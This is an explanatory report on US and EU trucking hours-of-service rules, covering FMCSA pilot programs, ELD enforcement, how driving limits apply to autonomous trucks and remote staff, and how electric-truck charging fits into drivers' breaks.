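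The 11-hour driving limit leaves this run less slack than the window does. The planned driving takes 10 hours and 55 minutes, about five minutes under the limit. If driving times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the driver will run out of driving time on about 39% of trips, even if loading always takes exactly two hours. To reduce that to one trip in a hundred, the planner would have to cut the distance to about 560 miles. Real traffic tends to cause more very long delays than a bell curve predicts, so the driver may run out of time more often than that even at 560 miles.

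A planner should therefore estimate the chance of finishing within each limit, using past arrival and departure times for the same warehouse and time of day. If the chance is too low, the carrier can book a later delivery, arrange for a second driver to take over or reserve a parking space on the way, preferably at the start of the day.

### Pausing the 14-hour clock

FMCSA is preparing to test a rule that would help with delays at the dock. Its Split Duty Period Pilot Program would let a driver pause the 14-hour window once per shift, for 30 minutes to three hours. The driver could spend the pause off duty, in the sleeper berth, or on duty at a pickup or delivery location. The 11-hour and weekly limits would stay the same.

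In the example, the driver could count the extra hour at the dock as a pause. The window would then close at 9 p.m. rather than 8 p.m., so the 8:25 p.m. arrival would be legal with 35 minutes left. But the pause would not add driving time. If ordinary traffic delayed the truck by six minutes, the driver would still have to stop at the 11-hour limit.

Drivers with a sleeper berth can sometimes get similar relief already. If the carrier releases a driver from duty for two consecutive hours while warehouse staff load the trailer, that time can count as one of the two rest periods in a sleeper split, provided the driver completes the split later. Time the driver spends loading freight or looking after the truck does not count.

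In its 2025 notice, FMCSA defends the pause partly by comparing two drivers who each take 10 hours off between shifts. One works 14 hours, including 8 of driving. The other adds three hours of driving at the end and works 17. Both reach the 70-hour limit after the same five days, but by then the second driver has driven for 46 hours and the first for only 40. The extra driving also comes at the end of very long days. Equal working hours are therefore not enough to show that the two schedules are equally safe.

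The agency has a better argument about sleep times. A driver who uses the full pause in this way starts each shift three hours later than the last, while one who drives as much as possible under the present rules starts each shift two and a half hours earlier. Moving sleep later is generally less disruptive than moving it earlier.

FMCSA dropped the pause from its 2020 rule after commenters warned that carriers and warehouses would pressure drivers to use it. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association supports the pilot but wants only drivers to decide when to pause. It calls the existing ways of reporting coercion inadequate and asks for anonymous reporting in the pilot's phone app (Land Line, *OOIDA backs hours-of-service provisions, but says drivers must be in charge*, 2026). The concern about pressure is reasonable, because a warehouse has less reason to hurry if a driver can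 wait three hours without missing a delivery.

### More flexible sleep

FMCSA's other pilot would reduce the minimum period in the berth from seven hours to five, so drivers could split their rest into 6 and 4 hours or 5 and 5. FMCSA's *Pilot Program To Allow Commercial Drivers To Split Sleeper Berth Time* (2025) describes a laboratory study of 53 healthy people over a simulated five-day working week. Those who slept at night averaged 8.4 hours of sleep, those who split their sleep 7.2 hours, and those who slept during the day 6.4 hours, but the sleep schedule did not affect their performance on mental tests or in a driving simulator.

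This suggests that split sleep may suit drivers who would otherwise have to sleep during the day, but it does not support splitting a full night's sleep. A laboratory is also quieter than a truck stop. FMCSA cites two studies against the change, one by Hertz in 1987 and one by the National Transportation Safety Board in 1995. Both linked split rest in sleeper berths with a higher risk of death. Drivers who split their rest may also have had harder schedules, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of splitting.

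Neither full pilot has started. FMCSA (2026) ran two short pre-tests with nine drivers each between April and July 2026, and plans to begin the pilots in 2027 with 256 drivers each. The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* reports that FMCSA published further details on 6 and 7 October and is accepting comments until 7 December.

Each driver will work under both the present rules and the exemption, so researchers can compare the same person under each. Under FMCSA's 2025 plan, drivers would spend one month under the present rules and three under the exemption. Drivers will take reaction-time tests, rate their sleepiness and wear wrist devices that estimate sleep.

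The pilots should be able to detect a moderate change in alertness but not a moderate change in fatal crashes. Three months with 256 drivers amounts to 64 years of driving, or about 6.4 million miles if each driver covers 100,000 miles a year. At a rate of roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles, researchers would expect about one-tenth of a fatal crash. A pilot with no deaths would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the exemption makes fatal crashes more or less likely.

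### Certifying the logging devices

A schedule is unreliable if the log it starts from is wrong. American ELD manufacturers certify their own products and don't have to submit them for independent testing. Europe requires tachographs to pass type approval, including security tests, before they go on sale, and approved workshops inspect them regularly. These checks have not eliminated fraud, but type approval gives authorities a chance to reject a bad device before drivers use it.

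FMCSA mostly removes non-compliant electronic logging devices (ELDs) after they are already on its approved list. It revoked 38 in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to Gallagher's *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). On 12 November 2026 it removed another 121. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that FMCSA had already revoked 60 that year and that it reinstated one of the 121 within a week. The approved list contained 992 devices in February, according to Land Line's *ELD crack down continues as feds revoke nine devices*.

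Removing devices one by one can leave a fault in other products on the list because many brands share the same underlying software, as Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) points out. FMCSA has acknowledged that self-certification made it easy for companies to re-register revoked devices. In December 2025 it announced a complete overhaul of its vetting process, which may end self-certification. Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) gives November 2026 as the agency's target date for proposing changes to the ELD rules. The proposal was still pending when Land Line reported the reinstatement.

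Independent testing before sale would be a better safeguard than revocation alone, although it would raise costs and could delay updates. Testers would also have to check later software versions, because a device can change after it passes.

Carriers have until 12 January 2027 to replace the revoked devices. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) explains that inspectors will then treat drivers who still use one as having no ELD and place them out of service, meaning they may not continue the trip. Until they have a replacement, drivers should use paper logs or logging software. Dispatchers may lose their live data in the meantime, so they need to confirm remaining hours with the driver and leave more slack in the plan.

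### Tampered logs at the roadside

Since 1 April 2026, inspectors have also placed drivers out of service if ELD tampering has produced a false log. The change is in the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance's inspection criteria, not in a new FMCSA regulation.

According to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026), the outcome depends on whether the inspector can work out approximately when the driver drove and rested. Even with a false entry, other evidence, such as fuel receipts or location records, may be enough to reconstruct the day. If tampering has made that impossible, the inspector cannot establish that the driver has had enough rest to continue.

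Planning software should also check a driver's log against the truck's location history and warehouse records. If they conflict, the software should stop assigning work to that driver until someone has resolved the conflict. The carrier should also investigate who altered the record, because people other than the driver may have had a reason to do it.

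## Which hours limits apply when the truck drives itself

Hours-of-service law limits how long people may drive but does not limit how long a truck may run. When software drives, the legal question is who still counts as the driver. Section 395.2 of the federal regulations defines driving time as all time "at the driving controls of a commercial motor vehicle in operation". That definition is based on a driver in a cab and does not mention automation, observers or remote staff.

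| Role | Do the driving limits apply in the United States now? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Yes | The federal definition |
| Observer | Probably not, with more doubt if the observer sits behind the wheel | An inspection specialist and Aurora |
| Nobody aboard | No, because there is no one to limit | FMCSA's 2018 interpretation |
| Remote driver | Probably | The federal definition, read broadly |
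| Remote assistant | Probably not | No specific rule |
| Person sharing a trip with an ADS | Yes while driving or standing by at the wheel; unclear while resting | No specific rule |

Where the table has "probably" or "unclear", FMCSA or a court could still decide otherwise.

### Safety drivers and observers

The 11-hour driving limit and the 14-hour window apply in full to a safety driver, even on a day when the driver never touches the wheel.

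Observers are harder to classify. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance told Overdrive that the hours limits apply to a safety driver but not to an observer. He bases the distinction on what the person is there to do, whereas the federal definition depends on where the person is.

The two tests gave different results once Aurora's observers moved from the back seat to the driver's seat. The observers are still not drivers by Sova's test, but on a literal reading they are, because they spend the whole trip at the driving controls of a moving truck.

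Sova's test fits the purpose of the law better, because the limits exist to keep tired people from driving. But Paccar asked for the move as a precaution, which seems useful only if the person might sometimes act. Sova's organisation represents inspectors and does not write the hours rules, so his view is a good guide to what may happen at the roadside but does not bind FMCSA.

Aurora agrees with him about driving limits. A spokesperson told Overdrive that Aurora's observers "remain subject to 'on-duty' rules" because they hold commercial licences, and that company policy gives them breaks for meals and the toilet.

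The on-duty rules restrict only driving, so an observer who never drives could lawfully stay on duty for 18 hours. Those hours count towards the daily window and the weekly total only if the observer also drives a commercial truck.

This has an odd result on Aurora's lane from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which is about 1,000 miles long and takes 18.2 hours at an average of 55 mph. An observer who comes on duty at departure could not legally drive after the fourteenth hour, so for about the last 230 miles the person behind the wheel would not be allowed to take over. Changing observers on the way would solve this. Aurora said in February 2026 that its trucks on the lane would comply with the hours rules, but that could mean either that it will change observers or that it reads the rules as not requiring a change.

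European Regulation 561/2006 defines a driver as anyone who drives, even briefly, or who is carried in the vehicle "to be available for driving if necessary". This covers a safety driver wherever they sit in the vehicle. It excludes someone who is there only to observe, but the company would have to show that it never expected that person to drive.

### When the cab is empty

In 2018, FMCSA interpreted its safety regulations as not requiring a human driver, according to a press release from the Office of Congressman Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). If a truck has no human driver, nobody accumulates driving time, so the hours rules don't require the truck to stop.

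The industry wants Congress or FMCSA to put this interpretation into a statute or regulation, partly because an interpretation is easier to withdraw. The interpretation also covers only the self-driving truck. The usual hours limits still apply to the local driver who brings the trailer to the terminal and to anyone sent to drive a broken-down truck home.

Aurora planned to stop using observers in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly met that schedule. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that in July the company launched its second-generation trucks, based on the International LT, with no observer aboard. It deployed them across its ten driverless routes, which presumably include Fort Worth to Phoenix.

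Some autonomous trucks still carry an observer. FreightWaves, citing Morgan Stanley, reports that Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved operation without one. Whether a truck arriving in Phoenix has a person in it therefore depends on its manufacturer.

### Does automation halve the trip?

Aurora says its system will cut transit time on this lane roughly in half. Overdrive reports Aurora's claim that the time will be cut "in half" once the company has fully validated the system. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless semi-trucks begin 1,000-mile runs between Phoenix and Texas* gives the reduction as "nearly half" and attributes it to the rest that human drivers must take.

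Eliminating rest alone saves less time. A solo driver who averages 55 mph drives for 11 hours, rests for 10 and drives for another 7.2. With one 30-minute break, the trip takes about 28.7 hours. An automated truck at the same speed takes 18.2 hours, which is 37% less.

In *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, Jacobs reports that the automated trip takes roughly 15 hours. That implies an average of about 67 mph, which is possible where the speed limit is 75 or more but leaves little time for traffic or refueling. A human driver at that average would need 25.5 hours, so automation would cut the trip time by 41%.

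| Assumption | Automated truck | Solo driver | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both average 55 mph | 18.2 hours | 28.7 hours | 37% |
| Both average 67 mph | 15 hours | 25.5 hours | 41% |
| Truck averages 67 mph, driver 55 mph | 15 hours | 28.7 hours | 48% |
| Both average 55 mph, but the driver has already driven 4 hours that day | 18.2 hours | 38.7 hours | 53% |
| Both average 55 mph, with an hour's trailer transfer at each end of the automated trip | 20.2 hours | 28.7 hours | 30% |

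The third row comes close to Aurora's claim, but part of its saving comes from assuming that the human drives more slowly. In the fourth row, the driver runs out of hours just short of Phoenix and needs a second 10-hour rest, but a competent dispatcher would have assigned a different driver.

Ordinary delays could also raise the saving to half. At 55 mph, the solo driver would have to lose another 7.7 hours to meals, fuel, looking for parking or waiting for the customer to open, while the automated truck lost none. Some real trips are probably like that. Without such delays, automation saves the largest share of time on a trip just too long for one day. On a 610-mile trip at 55 mph, for example, the required rest and break take up 49% of the driver's time.

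The choice of a solo driver as the comparison matters even more. Two drivers who take turns resting in the sleeper berth can legally cover the lane in little more than the driving time. So can a relay in which a fresh driver takes over at a terminal along the way. The automated truck saves little time over either, and its advantage is that the carrier does not pay two drivers.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

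A person who steers a truck from a desk is operating it, and the federal definition of driving time does not require the controls to be in the cab. The sensible reading is that remote driving counts toward driving-hour limits as ordinary driving does. However, FMCSA has not adopted a specific rule on remote driving, and a company could argue that because the regulation was written for cabs, "driving controls" means the controls attached to the truck.

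Remote assistants have a better case for exemption because they have no driving controls in the ordinary sense. If they also drive trucks, their desk work can still count toward their hours, because a commercial driver's paid work for another employer is on-duty time. Someone who works five eight-hour shifts at a remote centre has used 40 hours of the 60- or 70-hour limit before starting a weekend run.

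FMCSA has known about this gap for some time. Its early-stage notice *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019) asked which of its regulations it should change for automated trucks. A supplement, *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), focused on Level 4 and 5 trucks. It asked whether carriers should have to notify the agency that they run such trucks, a question highlighted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety* (2023). It also asked how far rules written for drivers, including hours limits, should apply to remote assistants who do not drive.

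FMCSA sent a draft rule to the White House for review in December 2023. The current version is titled "Motor Carrier Operation of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles", and one of its aims is to "recognize the difference between human operators and ADS", according to Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions*. The agency planned to publish the proposal in August 2026. It had not done so by 3 September, Lockridge reports, and the Department of Transportation's strategy of that date gave no new deadline. No proposal is known to have appeared since.

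Even then, the rule may not settle which hours limits apply. Lockridge lists the subjects it could amend: licensing and driver qualifications, drug and alcohol testing, driving and operational requirements, vehicle parts, and inspection and maintenance. The list does not name hours of service, though they might come under operational requirements.

### When a person and the software share the driving

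Suppose a person drives a truck 50 miles to the highway, the ADS drives the next 900 miles, and the person drives the last 50. At 55 mph, the person drives for 1.8 hours in total, with 16.4 hours in between. The legal category of those 16.4 hours determines whether the trip can run straight through.

If the person lies in the sleeper berth with no duty to respond, the arrangement resembles a team of two human drivers, one resting while the other drives. The time would count as rest, and the person would start the last leg with all their driving hours available. If the person has to sit at the wheel in case the ADS requests help, as at Level 3, the time is driving time on the plain wording of the definition, and the truck would have to stop for ten hours on the way.

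A person who rests in the berth but must come forward when called falls between the two. Federal rules treat time when a driver must be ready to work as on-duty time, which suggests that the person's time in the berth would not count as rest. This is sensible because someone who has just woken is poorly prepared to take over a heavy truck.

Electronic logging devices (ELDs) would also need to change. They were not designed to record whether a person or the software was driving, so they could automatically count hours of rest as driving time if the resting driver stayed logged in as the driver.

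Jeff Loftus, who headed FMCSA's technology division, said the agency was trying to anticipate exemption requests from companies whose drivers and automated systems would "switch back and forth" as a team. FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations* quotes him asking what changes to the hours rules this would require. FMCSA later proposed a driving-simulator study of such teams, partly to help it judge requests for relief from the hours limits.

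### Why FMCSA refused Pronto longer hours

Pronto.ai sold Copilot, a driver-assistance system for trucks that left the human in charge. The company argued that the software made driving easier, and asked that drivers who used it be allowed to drive for 13 hours within 15 hours of coming on duty, rather than 11 within 14.

According to *FMCSA Denies Request for Longer Workdays for Autonomous-Truck Drivers* (Lockridge, 2020), Pronto offered in return to use cameras that would detect signs of fatigue, alert the driver and send video to the carrier. If a driver stopped responding, a "Safe Landing" function would try to slow the truck gradually to a stop. Drivers would also have to take a day of training.

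Nearly 300 commenters opposed the request and six supported it. The opponents included the Teamsters union, the California Highway Patrol and the Truckload Carriers Association. Some objected that there were no safety measurements for such systems. Others thought an exemption would give Pronto an unfair advantage over competitors.

FMCSA refused Pronto's request in 2020. The agency wrote that the idea of technology reducing a driver's workload "appears reasonable on the surface", but that it had no data on how much the system affected fatigue and alertness. Without such data, Pronto had not shown that its drivers would be at least as safe as drivers under the ordinary limits.

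FMCSA's refusal was sound given the evidence it had. Reducing a driver's work does not necessarily reduce fatigue, and a driver with little to do may become drowsy or stop checking the road. The cameras and Safe Landing would have helped only after a driver had become inattentive. They also offer little protection against the failure in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, where people looked straight at an obstacle and still waited for the car to brake.

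The decision does not settle what would happen with a Level 4 truck. A driver allowed to sleep while the ADS drives has a chance to recover, whereas Pronto's drivers had to stay awake and watch for two extra hours. But the refusal does suggest that a future applicant would need to measure alertness in people who work the proposed schedule, because a record of miles without a crash would not be enough.

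### How two bills would count hours

Congress could settle some of these questions before FMCSA does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), which Fong introduced, would require the Department of Transportation to amend its rules by 30 September 2027. They would have to make clear that hours limits and the requirements for logging devices and drug testing do not apply to an ADS, or to a truck "operating with an ADS engaged and without a human driver on board".

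That would make the legal position of trucks with no one in the cab more secure, but the bill is less clear about remote staff. It defines a remote driver as a driver who is not seated at the truck's own controls "but is able to operate the vehicle", and remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives in response to an event. The exemption depends on whether a driver is *on board*, so a remote driver who watches the truck for 14 hours, ready to steer, might have no hours limit as long as the ADS stays engaged.

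The BUILD America 250 Act, a much larger transport bill that a House committee approved in May 2026, is stricter. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) interprets the bill to mean that any time a remote or fallback driver spends monitoring an automated truck counts as driving time. A fallback driver here is the person who must take over from a Level 3 system.

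Published accounts describe the remote staff covered by this differently, probably because they use shorthand for the bill's wording. Peters and colleagues quote the bill's term for the assistants it covers, "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task". Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says that hours limits would apply to safety drivers and "certain" remote drivers and assistants, while FreightWaves restricts the clause to people "who actually perform the driving task". Both descriptions fit the bill's term.

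On this reading, the clause would not apply to an assistant who only tells a truck that it may use a gap in the median, but it would apply to one who steers or brakes. SAE's definition of the driving task includes watching the road, so an assistant who checks whether a school bus has its lights on, as in the Austin incident, is arguably doing a small part of that task. Until the department defines "covered", lawyers could argue either way about whether the clause applies to such an assistant.

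It is also uncertain how an employer would count the time. An assistant who answers 20 requests an hour at 30 seconds each would spend 80 minutes of an eight-hour shift answering them, well under the 11-hour driving limit. But if the assistant is "monitoring" for the whole shift, all eight hours count, and only three hours of legal driving remain that day.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary, *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*, omits the clause and mentions only unspecified requirements for operators. It adds that a new advisory committee would recommend how existing federal rules should apply to remote drivers, remote assistants and driverless dispatch operators. Peters and colleagues list hours of service among the advisory committee's topics, along with how many trucks one person may be responsible for. Later rules may therefore refine the clause.

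Fong's office says in a press release that the provisions the House committee passed exempt fully automated trucks from hours rules, as his original bill did. Neither the committee's summary nor the two law firms' accounts mention such an exemption, so the press release may be describing the original bill. A law could exempt a truck with no one aboard and still limit the hours of the person monitoring it remotely.

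The bill would require a human operator aboard any automated truck carrying enough hazardous material to need warning placards. If that operator has to be ready to drive, a solo operator on the Phoenix lane would need the same overnight stop as any other driver, and the 37% saving would disappear. It is unclear how the law would treat an operator with no driving duties, and Aurora's observers raise a similar question.

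### Whether a limit on monitoring would reduce fatigue

There is little direct evidence on people who monitor automated trucks from a desk, so the case for the clause has to rely on studies of similar tasks. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Greenlee and colleagues found that drivers in a simulated automated car also got worse at detecting hazards within 40 minutes.

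Attention therefore fails long before the 11-hour limit. That limit and the 30-minute break after eight hours address sleepiness from long days and short nights, which is a danger at a desk as well as in a cab, but they do almost nothing about boredom in the first hour. Air traffic control is a closer model, since British rules generally require controllers to take a 30-minute break for every two hours at their position.

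In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people remotely supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10 to 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. Even among the five best performers, four were distracted more than a third of the time, and the second-best did well by switching attention back and forth.

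This suggests that people can do such work without constant concentration when the system presents them with tasks and can wait for an answer. It does not support relying on a distracted person to notice a danger that the truck has missed. The case for hours limits is therefore strongest for remote drivers and anyone whose job is to spot trouble unprompted. For assistants who only answer questions, the pace of requests may matter more than the length of the shift, because someone answering the hundredth similar question of the day could be careless even after enough sleep.

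The clause would probably disrupt operations less than the same limit does in a cab. A truck stops for the night when its driver runs out of hours, but it can keep going when a remote worker does, because a colleague takes over. A centre with eight-hour shifts would hardly have to change anything, while one with 12-hour shifts would have to give each person at least an hour of breaks or other work per shift.

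If monitoring counts as driving time but waiting for a request does not, companies may avoid the limit by having nobody watch a truck until it requests help. That might be safe if the truck reliably detects its own problems, but otherwise it would remove the person who might notice what the truck missed. Regulators could avoid rewarding this by limiting the whole shift for all remote staff who can affect a truck's movement, with shorter periods at the screen for those who must watch continuously.

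## How batteries and charging constrain an electric fleet

A driverless truck is not subject to a driver's daily limit, but an electric truck still has to stop when its battery runs low. Planning software therefore has to forecast energy use as carefully as it forecasts a driver's hours. The two forecasts interact because a driver can charge the truck during a required rest.

### Range as a probability

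Suppose a leg needs 450 kWh on average and the truck has 500 kWh available. The energy a trip takes varies from day to day. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 kWh, the truck runs short on about 5% of trips, even with the 50 kWh margin. A carrier that accepts a risk of only 1% needs 520 kWh, so the planner has to add a charging stop, shorten the leg or refer the decision to a person.

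Adding the missing 20 kWh at 350 kW takes less than four minutes, though leaving the highway and plugging in take longer. At 1.8 kWh a mile, the leg is 250 miles long, and shortening it to about 239 miles would also meet the limit. Asking a dispatcher helps only if she knows something the forecast doesn't include, for example that the trailer is half empty.

The 500 kWh is an estimate too. If the battery has aged and holds 4% less than the software assumes, the truck has 480 kWh and the risk of running short triples to 16%.

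An electric truck needs more energy to roll and climb with a heavier load, and a headwind adds drag. In cold weather, the cab and battery need heating, and the battery delivers less energy. Hills are harder to account for because the truck recovers some energy on the way down. Irannezhad and Guo (2026), in *Hours-of-service-aware siting of charging and battery-swapping stations*, divide each route into one-kilometre segments and use the slope to calculate whether the truck draws or returns energy.

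Published consumption figures differ widely. *Assessing Geographical and Seasonal Influences on Energy Efficiency of Electric Drayage Trucks* (2025) cites real-world figures of 0.80 to 1.20 kWh per kilometre on urban roads and 1.30 to 1.80 on highways. The highway figures equal 2.1 to 2.9 kWh a mile, so the 1.8 kWh a mile used here is optimistic for a heavy truck at highway speed. At the highway rates, 450 kWh would last only 155 to 215 miles.

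Measured errors in predicting energy use are scarce for highway trucks. *Power Estimation and Optimal Work-Charging Scheduling of Construction Electric Vehicles* (2026) tested a model that predicts the energy construction vehicles use over short periods of work. On data it had not seen, the model was wrong by 17% to 18% on average. Much of that error may come from coarse measurement, because the vehicles reported their charge only to within a percentage point or so, and the shortest periods used 3% of the battery. Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over a long trip, so the figure is a poor guide to the error over a 250-mile leg.

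More operating data from electric trucks is becoming available. Öko-Institut's *Synthesis report on the ELV-Live research project* draws on telematics from more than 800 electric-truck journeys in Germany. FACTS Magazine's *Real-world operational data reveal the potential of battery-electric trucks* describes data from over 3,000 tours, apparently the manufacturer's own. One of the trucks covers about 600 km a day at an average of 36 tonnes, with about half its charging sessions at public points. This is decent evidence that such trips are possible. To learn how far to trust its energy forecasts, a carrier has to save the prediction made before each trip and compare it with the energy the truck used.

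The planner should also update the forecast on the road. Suppose the truck in the example has used 245 kWh by the halfway point instead of the expected 225. If the cause was a one-off traffic jam, the second half should still take 225, and the chance of running short is about 8%. If it was a headwind that will last all day, the second half should take 245 as well, and the chance rises to about 32%. (Both figures assume a standard deviation of 21 kWh for the remaining half.)

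Bad weather affects many trucks on the same morning. In a fleet of 40 trucks, each with a 5% risk of needing rescue on a typical day, a planner might expect two rescues, but a cold snap can leave ten trucks needing the same few chargers.

### Charging in an American driver's day

A 30-minute break spent charging at an average of 350 kW adds 175 kWh, enough for about 97 miles at 1.8 kWh a mile, or 60 to 84 miles at the highway figures above. The average power matters more than the charger's rated power because a battery accepts less power as it fills.

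American law makes it easy to combine this break with charging. Since FMCSA (2020) relaxed the rule, any 30-minute period without driving counts, whether the driver is on or off duty, so a driver can spend the whole break attending the charger.

Under FMCSA's *§395.2 Definitions* (2025), a driver may log a stop as off duty only if relieved of all responsibility for the vehicle and its cargo and free to do as he or she likes. The guidance does not mention charging. J. J. Keller lists fuelling as on-duty work, so plugging in and unplugging probably count as on-duty work too. While the vehicle charges, a driver who can walk away is off duty, but a driver the carrier expects to watch the session is not.

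The distinction affects the weekly total and especially the 10-hour rest. FMCSA's guidance treats messages that a driver must repeatedly answer during that rest as work. If a charger keeps sending fault alerts to a sleeping driver's phone, it could therefore interrupt both the driver's sleep and the legally required rest period, so the alerts should go to someone on shift.

In comments reported in FreightWaves' *FMCSA urged to factor electric trucks into detention study*, the insurers' association NAMIC said that charging takes 30 minutes to eight hours and that drivers also spend time reaching the charger and waiting for another truck to leave. Moving up in the queue may also interrupt a driver's required 30-minute break.

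The 600-mile run in the earlier section on hours took a diesel truck 13.4 hours, with 35 minutes left in the 14-hour window. An electric truck needs 1,080 kWh for the same run. If it starts with 500 kWh, it has to get the other 580 from chargers on the way, which takes 99 minutes at 350 kW. Thirty of those minutes overlap with the driver's break, and the other 69 extend the run to almost 14.6 hours. The driver has to stop about 31 miles short of the customer and rest for 10 hours. With chargers that average 1 MW, the same energy takes 35 minutes and the run fits in the window. Neither case leaves any reserve in the battery, so a real plan would be tighter.

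### When charging counts as rest in Europe

European drivers take a longer break, 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving, but have fewer options for how to use it. Trans.info's *EU rest rules can leave fully charged HGVs blocking public chargers* cites guidance from CORTE, a European enforcement organisation, that charging can count as a break or rest if the driver can use the time freely and does not have to supervise the charger.

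Caplin's *The Future of Charging Electric Vehicles and Drivers’ Hours* gives a tachograph firm's account of a March 2024 enforcement meeting in Brussels. The consensus was that drivers should record plugging in and unplugging as "other work", and that touching the equipment or moving the truck interrupts the break. A driver who takes a 45-minute break at a charger therefore stops for perhaps 50 minutes.

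*Is faster charging always better for heavy-duty vehicles?*, from Einride, a Swedish company that runs electric and driverless trucks, claims that charging at over 1 MW would let a truck take on enough energy during its required breaks to keep driving up to the daily limit. At 80 km/h, a truck covers 360 km in four and a half hours and uses 468 to 648 kWh, assuming highway consumption of 1.3 to 1.8 kWh per km. Replacing that energy in a 45-minute break requires an average of 624 to 864 kW, which is within the charger's capacity. The truck also needs a battery large enough to hold the energy and able to accept that power for most of the stop.

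Charging is a bigger problem during overnight rest. A truck may be fully charged after an hour or two, but if its driver moves it to an ordinary parking space, the 11-hour rest may have to start again. So the truck stays at a fast charger that other drivers need. Removing the tachograph card before moving the truck does not help, because the tachograph still records the movement, and driving without a card is a separate offence.

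In April 2026 Tobias Wagner, a long-haul driver, asked Germany's transport minister for a narrow exception modelled on the one for ferries and trains. It would let a driver move the truck briefly after charging and extend the rest by the time taken. Current law already allows a split rest, with three hours at the charger and nine more after moving, but this takes an hour longer than an unbroken rest.

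The exception seems reasonable if the move takes a few minutes early in the evening. It would do more harm at two in the morning, when the driver would have to wake up for the charging company's benefit. Limiting the hours when trucks can be moved, or having staff move them, would avoid this. Trans.info also mentions low-speed automated repositioning, which might let the driver stay asleep, but it is unclear how the rules would treat a driver sleeping in a moving truck.

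Trans.info's *Rest or work?* reports that trade unions in the Czech Republic argue charging can't be genuine rest because it demands attention and responsibility. Whether they are right depends on the equipment. A driver who has to restart a faulty charger twice in 45 minutes has not rested, even if the tachograph records a break. Participants at a workshop described in IRU's *Putting people at the centre of the EU’s electric fleet transition* (2026) warned that countries were starting to interpret the rules differently. The European Commission's director for land transport said there that breaks "must remain real" and that the Commission would assess whether the rules needed further clarification.

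### What better planning saves

Planning software can reduce the delay by choosing where to stop and for how long. *Optimizing the Journey* (2024), from the Technical University of Munich, simulates this for tours of 650 to 700 km under the European rules. At each possible stop, the program records the remaining charge and whether the driver still has to rest for 45 minutes, 30 minutes or not at all. It then tries every charging time up to 100 minutes and every permitted break. Charging and rest can overlap, so charging adds time only if it takes longer than the break.

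The program works backwards from the destination to find the cheapest sequence of stops, and recalculates at each stop to account for traffic or occupied chargers. It can also split the driver's break into two parts, of 15 minutes and 30 minutes. Two short charges at a medium battery level can be faster than one long charge because the truck avoids the last part of charging, which is slow.

This halved the time lost relative to a diesel truck, compared with decisions like those a driver would make. Keeping the loss below 30 minutes a day with a 500 kWh battery required charging points every 50 km on average, 700 to 1,500 kW of charging power, and chargers that were available more than 75% of the time. These conditions are demanding, and the simulation omits the effect of battery temperature on charging, so the loss could be greater in winter.

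In *Rollout-Based Charging Strategy for Electric Trucks with Hours-of-Service Regulations (Extended Version)*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2023) present an approximate planning method meant to be fast enough to use on the road. Its plans came close to the best possible in simulations on Swedish roads, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of stations. However, the method assumes that travel times and energy use are known in advance, and this is the assumption a carrier can least rely on.

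Irannezhad and Guo study where to build charging stations. Their model of 12 Australian freight corridors counts charging as a delay only when it takes longer than the driver's rest. The model assumes more frequent breaks than Australia's standard rules require, so it probably makes charging look somewhat easier to fit into a driver's schedule. In a study of routes averaging 500 km, El Habti, Braekers and D'Haen (2026) conclude that charging during drivers' breaks can narrow the cost gap between electric and combustion trucks.

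*En-route Charging Coordination for Electric Trucks* (2026) argues that charging choices have become too complex to leave to the driver alone. The case for having software do the calculation is convincing, but drivers are still the first to see that a charger is broken or blocked by a parked trailer. They need an easy way to report this to the software, which could otherwise send more trucks to the same charger.

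### The override a dispatcher should not defeat

A battery management system is the controller that monitors a battery and limits or cuts its power to protect it. It measures the voltage of the cells, the current through the pack and the temperature at many points, and checks for current leaking into the truck's frame. It uses these readings to estimate the remaining charge and to set how much power the truck may draw or return at that moment.

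The battery management system stops or slows charging when a cell reaches its maximum voltage or becomes too hot or too cold. Cold matters because fast charging near or below freezing can coat the electrode with metallic lithium and permanently damage the cell. On the road, the system reduces power when a cell runs low or overheats. As a last resort, it opens the contactors, large switches that disconnect the battery from the rest of the truck.

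Disconnecting the high-voltage battery while the truck is in a traffic lane is dangerous. The motor stops, and the truck loses regenerative braking, which uses the motor to slow the truck and recharge the battery. The high-voltage battery usually also powers the steering assistance, the air compressor for the brakes and the charger for the small low-voltage battery that runs the computers. Reserves keep these systems working for a while, but the truck can no longer drive itself out of the lane.

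A gradual power limit leaves more choices about where to stop. At 1.8 kWh a mile, a truck needs about 117 kW to hold 65 miles per hour. With half that power, it can still drive slowly to an exit on level ground, but it can barely climb a steep hill. In an automated truck, the ADS should receive each new limit like any other fault report and choose a stopping place the truck can still reach.

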